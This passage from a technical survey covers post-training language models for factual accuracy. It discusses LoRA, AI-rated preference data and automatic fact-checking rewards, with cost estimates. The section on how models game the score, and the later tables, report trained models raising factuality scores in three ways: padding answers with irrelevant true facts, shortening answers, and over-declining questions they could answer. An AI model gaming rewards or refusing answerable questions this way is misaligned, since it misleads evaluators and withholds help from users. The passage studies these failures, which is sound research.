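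In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines argue that such a small correction can learn as much as full training in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting, and found that LoRA matched full training even at rank 1.

They explain this by how little information reinforcement learning provides. Each answer receives one reward, which carries about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning supplies roughly one bit per token, so a large dataset can exceed a small adapter's capacity. If they are right, LoRA should suit teaching a model when to abstain, which takes little information.

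Later studies are less uniformly favourable:

- Yin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Its average score rose from 40.5% to 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32 and to 44.9% with full training. DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%. Rank 1 was too small. However, they used the same learning rate for every method, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full training.
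- Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B on very hard mathematics. LoRA scored between 76% and 79% at ranks from 1 to 32, against 77.3% for full training in the same run. At rank 64 it scored 73.1%, and at rank 128 it collapsed to 4.7%. On logic puzzles it fell well short, with 11.8% against 19.1%.
- *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of PPO on human preferences in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training of LLaMA 7B. It also cites a project that improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for about $9.

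Thinking Machines had seen no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat think the batch size, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule all contributed to the difference. They used the same settings for every rank, so tuning might have prevented the collapse. Small differences between scores mean little, because full training averaged 73% over three runs with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. A group that starts at a rank between 8 and 32 and tries several learning rates can reasonably expect to come close to full training on mathematics.

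Nobody has shown the same for factual accuracy in reinforcement learning. Models that score equally on one test may also behave differently elsewhere. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave a model's weight matrices with very different structures.

### The memory sum again

With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 252 GB of memory, not counting activations and answers in progress. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods, again using 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. A rank-32 adapter has about 80 million parameters, which take up 1.3 GB in training.

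| Method | Full training | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 17 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 140 GB | 15 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check | 126 GB | 15 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 15 GB |
| SimPO (no reference model) | 112 GB | 15 GB |

The LoRA column assumes that all the models share one frozen copy of the SFT model. The reference model is that copy with the adapter switched off, and the value and reward models each use their own adapter. A separately downloaded reward model of the same size would add 14 GB.

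Without LoRA, switching from PPO to GRPO or DPO reduces the minimum from four H100s to two. With LoRA, every method fits on one H100, and the choice of algorithm hardly affects memory. LoRA reduces running time much less. Thinking Machines calculates that each pass with LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full training, but this saving applies only to updating the policy. Updating took 36% of each step in Hu and colleagues' timings of PPO, so LoRA would save about 12% of the time. Generation took 56%, and DPO on existing pairs avoids it.

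### Asking a model to judge

None of these methods reduces the price of a human judgement. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was the first prominent attempt to do without many such judgements. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model used these principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a given principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The paper didn't compare AI and human feedback on the same task.

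Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison. Their prompt to the judge contained instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Response=". For the label, they used the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2" rather than its written reply, so a close call became something like 60% to 40%. Models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If a judge gives summary A 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 65% for A. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing also helped somewhat.

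With the best prompt, the largest judge agreed with human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. The team then trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. People preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, and the human-trained policy's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, each won about half the time. In a harmlessness test, the AI-trained policy gave harmless answers 88% of the time, the human-trained policy 76% and the SFT model 64%.

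The study provides little evidence about factual accuracy. Lee and colleagues noticed that in some summaries the policy trained on human feedback invented a detail, such as the writer's age, and the one trained on AI feedback did not. But when annotators ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, their rankings showed no significant difference between the two policies.

Using AI raters almost eliminates the cost of labelling. Lambert estimates that AI judgements cost under a cent each, so 50,000 would cost less than $500. The same number of human judgements, at $5 to $20 each, would cost at least $250,000. Lee and colleagues estimated a smaller saving, with AI labelling over ten times cheaper, but they were pricing a short task and 2023 models.

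The low price also helps with stale preference data. Lee and colleagues had the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to go out of date. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge labelled pairs of answers to train a reward model. This method saves on labelling but uses more computing, because the judge has to run throughout training.

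### From UltraFeedback to delta learning

Open developers adopted AI feedback in 2023. The UltraFeedback project collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from various models, and GPT-4 rated each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. That October, Hugging Face used these ratings to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The company first fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral 7B on conversations that ChatGPT had written, then ran DPO on pairs of UltraFeedback answers. Each stage took only a few hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr outscored Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. GPT-4 had rated the training data and also graded the benchmark, so the score partly measured how well Zephyr had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

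Zephyr showed that small groups could do preference training without buying human comparisons. Ivison and colleagues later found that UltraFeedback, the preference data Zephyr used, was the best of the 14 sets they tested, ahead of sets of human judgements more than twice its size. They attribute this more to its separate ratings for each aspect of an answer than to the quality of the answers. Two sets from the AlpacaFarm project allow a rougher comparison of human and AI raters. Training on about 9,700 human preferences gave a truthfulness score of 56.1, and training on about 19,500 GPT-4 preferences gave 57.7, both close to the starting score of 56.6.

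Training with DPO on AI-judged pairs has since become the normal preference stage in open recipes. Ai2, for example, used a language model as the judge for Tülu 3. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method of preference training, and reports that a smaller, carefully filtered mixture of public data sets beat larger individual data sets.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues made the data cheaper still by doing without a judge. They paired answers from a model with 3 billion parameters with answers from one with 1.5 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Both models were weaker than the 8-billion-parameter model they were training, yet DPO on these pairs brought it to about the level of Tülu 3 8B, which had relied on GPT-4o's judgements. This can work because the DPO loss rewards the policy for widening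 the gap between the two answers. The preferred answer has to be better than the rejected one in ways worth learning, but it doesn't have to be better than what the policy already writes. Ai2 applied the idea in Olmo 3, pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion.

Delta learning relies on the larger model being right more often on average, but nobody has checked which answer in a given pair is factually correct. If both answers invent a date and the larger model's is better written, the pair trains the policy to write better but not to be more accurate. In Kang and colleagues' work on biographies, a reward model trained on a stronger model's answers learned to reward claims that the policy had no basis for making. Delta learning may carry a similar risk, and it would be cheap to test whether its pairs lead a policy to make more unfounded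 claims.

### Objections to AI raters

The most serious objection to AI raters is that they pass on their own errors. A rater that has learned a misconception will score the correct answer lower, and the model being trained will learn the misconception too. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a rater's biases, and recommend human experts for high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

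Human raters also miss false statements and reward confidence, so replacing them with AI raters may not make accuracy worse. But a model's errors are harder to average out. If three people independently judge a claim, each with a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 78% of the time. Asking one model three times mostly repeats the same mistake. When Lee and colleagues averaged several lines of reasoning from one AI rater, its agreement with people got worse. Agreement with human raters, their main measure, can't reveal errors that people and models share. Letting the AI rater look up claims in a source is a more promising remedy.

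AI feedback can also move the cost elsewhere instead of removing it. GPT-4 could rate UltraFeedback's answers because OpenAI had already paid for its training, including its human data. A group that relies on such a judge depends on its price and on a company that may change or withdraw it. But Lee and colleagues also got useful results with small judges. When the judge was no larger than the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, although the judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, not far above chance. In the dialogue task, people preferred a model trained on its own ratings to its starting point 66% of the time. Delta learning needs no judge. These results make a group less dependent on a large lab's model for general quality, but not for factual accuracy, because a small judge usually knows less.

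Licence terms can also restrict the choice of judge. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and other large labs had similar clauses. It is unclear whether such a clause applies when a university trains a model that nobody sells. Open-weight judges avoid most of the problem, since DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen3 models came with permissive licences. A group still has to check each model's licence, because some are more restrictive. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 3B, the larger of the two models in the delta learning pairs, for non-commercial research only.

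### Sending the hard cases to people

A group can also let a model label everything and pay people to correct only the labels that are probably wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds these labels without knowing the right answers. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, so the method reverses it. People judge the pairs just short of that point, where the reward model's preference is weaker. A new reward model is then trained on the corrected labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the process repeats.

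On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and on summaries of Reddit posts, this approach reached the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human judgements. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from combining human and AI labels, but they hadn't selected which pairs people should judge.

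Seven percent of 50,000 comparisons is 3,500. At Lambert's prices, human labels for these would cost $17,500 to $70,000, and the AI labels would add less than $500. If raters looked up every claim, at the earlier estimate of $18 per comparison, the human labels would cost $63,000 instead of $900,000.

That saving may not carry over to factual errors. The method treats a pair as hard when its label doesn't fit the pattern the reward model learned. If the first judge mistook a fluent, confident falsehood for the truth, its label would usually fit that pattern, because the reward model learned from the same judge's labels. The pair would then count as easy, and the team sampled fewer than one in a thousand of the easy pairs for people to check. A team that cares about accuracy would do better to have people check pairs with content such as names, dates and figures, plus a random sample of the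 pairs that look easy.

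## Can automatic fact-checking supply the reward for truth?

Human and AI raters usually judge an answer by reading it, so they can miss a false statement that sounds right. An automatic fact-checker instead splits the answer into short claims, searches for evidence on each one and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports it. Developers can use the result as a reward, and models trained this way often make far fewer false statements. Much of the gain comes from leaving out claims the model would have got wrong, so the results depend heavily on how the reward treats answers with fewer claims.

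### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a model describes a hospital in a paragraph with ten claims, such as when it opened, who founded it and how many beds it has. The checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, retrieves passages from Wikipedia or a search engine, and uses a language model to judge whether the passages support the claim. If they support seven claims, contradict two and don't mention the tenth, the paragraph's precision is 70%. The tenth claim lowers the precision even if it is true.

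Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of score in *FActScore*, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. Human checking cost them about $4 per biography. Their automatic version came within 2% of the human score for a model as a whole, but that score is an average over many biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Training needs a score for each answer, and the mistakes within a single answer's score may not cancel out.

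Google DeepMind's *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) gives a better idea of accuracy on single claims. Its checker, SAFE, used Google Search and cost about 19 cents per answer, a twentieth of the price of human annotation. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. Even if every shared verdict was correct, SAFE's accuracy was about 93%. At that rate, about half of all ten-claim answers would contain at least one claim that SAFE misjudged.

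A third checker, VeriScore (2024), extracts only verifiable claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the running costs of FActScore, VeriScore and its own system, KLCF. All three used models of about 14 billion parameters on two H100s.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Tokens read per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 57,000 | 10.6 |
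| VeriScore | 33 | 334,000 | 10.9 |
| KLCF | 0 | 1,500 | 2.0 |

KLCF does its searching before training rather than during it. The team at Baidu sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and trained a second model to predict the verdicts. This second model was right about 82% to 83% of the time on a test set in which half the claims were true. The labels came from a larger model given Wikipedia text, so the second model's accuracy by human standards is unknown.

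Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were among the first to train on such scores. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write several answers to each prompt, scored the answers with FActScore, and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones for DPO training. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat with more than a million human comparisons, so a small amount of feedback aimed at errors improved accuracy more than a much larger amount of general feedback.

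Tian and colleagues checked their answers once, before training. Online reinforcement learning requires checking every new answer, and VeriScore's original program took about two minutes for each. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reduced this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 H100s.

### Reasoning training can increase hallucination

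Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming seemed to make models less reliable about facts, which was part of the motivation for this work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with related models that answer directly, using six benchmarks of long factual answers. The reasoning models had lower precision: 38.3% for QwQ 32B against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and 44.7% for DeepSeek R1 against 55.0% for DeepSeek V3. QwQ gave more correct facts per answer than Qwen (27 against 22), but R1 gave fewer than V3 (27 against 31).

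Li and Ng (2025), in the NeurIPS paper *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also found more hallucination after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. They attribute it to three features of training that rewards only a correct final answer:

- The updates are noisy when right answers are rare. If a model gets a problem right 1% of the time and writes eight answers, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them earns a reward.
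- The model has to keep varying its output to find right answers, and this randomness also produces false statements.
- Training can get stuck. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time always scores 0, so nothing pushes it towards a different one.

An answer that is correct by luck also gets the full reward, even when the reasoning before it contains false statements. To address this, Li and Ng check each reasoning step against supplied evidence and adjust the reward for the tokens in that step.

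Comparisons between released models can't isolate the cause, because the developers changed more than the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of one possible cause, the incentive to guess. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows average results on four benchmarks, answered without access to search results.

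| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| After training | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |

The model stopped declining questions, and its right answers rose by 4.6 points while its wrong ones rose by 10.2. This shows that rewarding only correctness can increase hallucination through guessing alone. The result doesn't test Li and Ng's explanation, because the training questions were factual rather than mathematical.

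### What the reward counts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward with three parts for long answers:

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B.$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is meant to keep answers relevant, and is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

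They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned it on about 3,000 prompts, and then ran GRPO on about 4,000. In the main run, $\lambda$ was 0 and $\mu$ was 0.1. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of correct facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time.

DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The team had selected the DPO pairs for precision and similar length without checking relevance. The gap may therefore come from the choice of pairs rather than from DPO itself, and a small group could improve that choice cheaply.

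*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing score called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved passages and scores the answer 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. On two benchmarks of long answers, training with this reward reduced the share of false claims from 61.9% to 37.5% for Qwen3 8B and from 66.2% to 37.7% for Qwen3 4B. Training with a reward based on VeriScore reduced it to 40.6% for the 8B model and 46.9% for the 4B model.

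An all-or-nothing score rewards a model most for deleting the claims that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the claims in an answer are independent and claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being right. The expected reward is the product of these probabilities, so deleting claim $i$ multiplies it by $1/p_i$. Deleting a claim with a 50% chance of being right doubles the expected reward, while deleting one with a 99% chance raises it by only 1%. A moderate KL penalty can therefore preserve the safe claims while the model drops the doubtful ones. The biographies fit this pattern, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

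Binary RAR is also more lenient than FActScore in that it penalizes only contradictions. It would not penalize the tenth claim about the hospital, which no passage mentions. This spares true but obscure details, but also invented ones that nobody has written about.

For short answers, the reward can be simpler because a reference answer is available. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. When the model was given web pages, this training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, from 43.5% to 19.4%. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

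Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. By the threshold arithmetic for abstention, if abstaining earns a reward of $a$, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
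| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior matched the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward the best of the three, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, uses the same weights as that reward. If the measure subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, the third setting would score highest. A medical service and a quiz app should set different penalties for wrong answers.

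### How models game the score

A model can raise its score without becoming more useful. The table shows how the main version of the three-part reward would score four possible answers to the question about the hospital if the judge preferred only the second to the original model's answer.

| Answer | Precision | Binary RAR | Three-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, seven supported | 0.70 | 0 | 0.64 |
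| The seven supported claims only | 1.00 | 1 | 0.98 |
| One safe claim | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Thirty true claims about hospitals in general | 1.00 | 1 | 0.97 |

Precision and Binary RAR each give the last three answers the same score. The three-part reward gives the single safe claim a lower score because of the $+1$ in the denominator, and its relevance bonus is just large enough to put the useful answer ahead of the irrelevant one.

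Models found these shortcuts in practice. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded precision alone, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures, to 74.5% precision and 38 correct facts per answer, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The model with the best factual scores was therefore the least preferred of the series. The relevance bonus raised the rate above 50%, but it fell below 50% again when the researchers gave detail more weight.

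Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to prevent very short answers. In one comparison, the model could score well with brief, uninformative answers at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main run with Qwen3 8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the right setting probably varies by model. In that run, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. The VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2% and produced vaguer answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't mention a relevance bonus in that comparison, so their result may not apply to the full three-part reward.

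KLCF addresses omissions by rewarding the policy for including facts from a checklist. The checklist for each question has about 11 facts that the base model stated in at least one sample and that Wikipedia supports. Training Qwen 2.5 14B with the truth score alone raised its FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6% but lowered its recall (how many correct facts it gave) on another benchmark from 0.66 to 0.37. With the checklist, FActScore was 61.2% and recall was 0.68.

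*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) also reports a loss of detail when training to reduce hallucination. Its reward gave a long answer 1 point only if evidence supported every claim, and deducted up to 0.2 for thin content, but the answers still became much shorter. Multiplying the paper's claim counts by its accuracy figures gives the number of true and false claims per answer for Qwen3 4B.

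| Task | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| General factual questions (LongFact) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Training was almost entirely beneficial on biographies, where most of the model's claims had been false. On LongFact, where about 90% had been true, training removed six true claims along with two false ones, which may well leave readers worse off. Precision improved on all three tasks despite this loss, so a team should report both the number of true claims and the number of false ones.

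The trained model also refused about 30% of the biography questions. The study counts a refusal as a fully correct answer, so refusals probably account for most of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to preserve detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't lengthen the answers, perhaps because the judge counted errors against the original model's longer answers. The other method rewarded each answer according to how many claims it made relative to the original model's. This lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

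### When the checker is unreliable

A checker that rejects correct answers makes guessing less attractive, the opposite of the effect shown earlier for human raters who miss errors. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, but the checker accepts only half of its right answers, perhaps because the wording differs from the reference. The model then earns 1 point 40% of the time and loses 1 point 60% of the time, for an average of −0.2. Abstaining scores 0, so the model does better by declining a question it would usually get right.

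In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the combined score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −3.6. The model therefore got essentially nothing right and declined about 96% of the questions. With the language-model checker, it got 56.6% right.

Wang and colleagues also required short answers to match the reference exactly, but without such a collapse. This may be because they scored a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, which made answering worthwhile whenever the model recognized a chance of success above 10%. A team with an unreliable checker can lower the threshold in this way to reduce the risk of excessive abstention, but its model will guess more.

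For long answers, Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini Flash as the judge than with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter about whether the source supported a claim. They didn't systematically test how accurate a judge needs to be.

A model may also learn the checker's particular mistakes. TruthRL's gain on CRAG was similar under three different judges, with 18.2% to 20.2% of answers judged wrong. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models as checkers in training and testing, but both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the results.

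A later comparison by another team was less favourable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with the VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR, then scored them on five benchmarks using a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
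| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen3 models, which Chen, Asai and colleagues had improved so much. This may be because the training prompts differed, or because a team has less reason to tune rival methods as carefully as its own. Even so, the published gains may not carry over to another group's model and prompts.

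The last column shows Luo and colleagues' method, which uses supervised fine-tuning. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and the team labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. The fine-tuned model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer. The training set had only 5,000 prompts, so this may be a cheaper way to use a fact-checker than online reinforcement learning, though it depends on a large lab's model for the rewriting.

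### Learning facts or learning when to keep quiet

Chen, Asai and colleagues report 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The paper's other figures allow a full breakdown for Qwen3 8B.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
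|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The model declined many questions that it would have got wrong, along with a few that it would have got right. It didn't learn new answers or forget old ones. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, at 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA.

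TruthRL gave a similar result when Llama 3.1 8B had to rely on memory. Averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. With retrieved documents, right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, so training seems to have improved the model's use of the facts in them. Qwen 2.5 7B showed no such improvement, so this gain is less dependable than the reduction in wrong answers.

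Models also learn to decline questions faster than they learn to answer them correctly. In Wang and colleagues' run with MiMo 7B, wrong answers on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA dropped sharply in the first 40 steps while accuracy barely moved. Accuracy later rose from 36.5% to 45.9%, but the training data included other TriviaQA questions. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions not used in training, accuracy went only from 1.9% to 2.2%, while wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%. The model had probably become better at recalling the kind of fact TriviaQA covers, without gaining much knowledge.

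Long answers leave more room for improvement because a model's answer rarely includes every relevant fact the model can produce. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original Llama model invented a founder and a founding date. After training by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, it left out the founder, gave the correct year and added the hospital's address. KLCF's checklist explicitly rewards this kind of recall, but by design, training with it can't add a fact that the base model never stated.

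Whether a model declines to answer may also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate in only half of the prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions. The PopQA, GPQA and TruthRL tests all included such an instruction. A developer who wants this behaviour in a product should put the instruction in the system prompt and also test the model without it.

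### A budget for one run

These papers report their hardware more often than their running times. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 72 H100s at once for an 8-billion-parameter model, 32 of them for fact-checking. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that costs about $5,200 a day. TruthRL's models were trained on eight H100s, which would cost $576 a day, but their answers are short and don't need to be checked claim by claim.

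Li, Wang and colleagues give the most useful timings, for a 14-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s. Each step used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 prompts. Generating the answers took 35 seconds, and updating the model and other work took 50 seconds. Checking the answers took 1,056 seconds with FActScore, or 93% of the whole step, and 127 seconds with KLCF. KLCF also needed about 20 hours of preparation on four H100s.

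The next table applies these timings to two lengths of run. The shorter is Li, Wang and colleagues' example of 100 steps, and the longer has as many answers as a typical Binary RAR run. The table uses a round price of $1 per thousand searches, which a team can replace with its supplier's price.

| | 51,200 answers | 256,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore: GPU time | $1,520 | $7,610 |
| FActScore: searches | $2,660 | $13,320 |
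| **FActScore: total** | **$4,180** | **$20,930** |
| KLCF: GPU time | $280 | $1,410 |
| KLCF: preparation | $240 | $240 |
| **KLCF: total** | **$520** | **$1,650** |

An 8-billion-parameter model would cost slightly less to train, because writing answers and updating the model would be faster. Checking would take about as long if the answers were the same length. Paying people $4 per answer to do the checking would cost about $205,000 for the shorter run and just over $1 million for the longer one.

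Searching is the easiest cost to reduce. FActScore needs about 2.7 million searches for the shorter run because it looks up every claim in every answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead searched for each prompt before training and saved up to ten web pages for each. At one search per prompt, the shorter run's 6,400 prompts would cost about $6. A local copy of Wikipedia avoids search fees but covers fewer subjects. Binary RAR also saves GPU time by checking the whole answer at once, and handles two to four times as many answers as VeriScore on the same hardware.

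KLCF's low total depends on its preparation. The Baidu team says the checklists and checking models can be reused for later runs and other model sizes, but it built separate sets for its 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Separate sets make sense because each represents what a particular base model knows. A group that changes its base model will probably need to budget for the preparation again.

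The budget should also include trial runs and some human checking. With one trial hour for each hour of the final run, the shorter KLCF run would cost about $800, including preparation. Having people check 250 answers from before training and 250 from after would add $2,000 at FActScore's price, for a total of about $2,800. The same plan with FActScore as the reward would cost about $10,400.

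## Can groups outside the large labs get the factuality gains?

A group outside the large labs can post-train a base model, adapt an open-weight model that a company has already post-trained, or run such a model unchanged. These options have very different costs.

| What the group does | What it pays for | Rough cost | What others have paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trains a base model | Training data, trial runs, final runs and months of staff time | Over $1 million for Tülu 3 | Pretraining |
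| Adapts a post-trained model | A source of feedback on errors, a short run and tests | From about $2,800 for a 14-billion-parameter model, plus staff time | Pretraining and general post-training |
| Runs a post-trained model | Hardware or a hosting service, and tests | Depends on the model and how much people use it | All the training |

Even running the strongest open-weight models can be expensive. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 2 bytes per parameter, it needs 5,600 GB of memory, or 70 H100s. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would reduce this to 18 H100s, which cost about $1,300 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. Most groups would pay a hosting service instead, but that isn't always much cheaper than using a closed model. When K3 came out, the benchmarking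 firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that it cost an average of $0.94 per task in the firm's general index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers who use open models complain more about running them than about their quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,400 developers in which 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 24% named maintenance, and 17% said the models weren't good enough.

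### What each training stage did in two open recipes

Ai2 published scores for each stage of post-training for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The table combines figures from *Tülu 3* and from Ettinger and colleagues. PopQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions.

| Test | Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
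| PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| PopQA | Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| PopQA | Olmo 3 7B Think | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| PopQA | Olmo 3 32B Think | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3 8B | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3 70B | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Preference training with DPO raised the TruthfulQA scores by 9 and 12 points, and reinforcement learning then changed them very little. This matches the earlier results for GPT-4 and Tülu 2.

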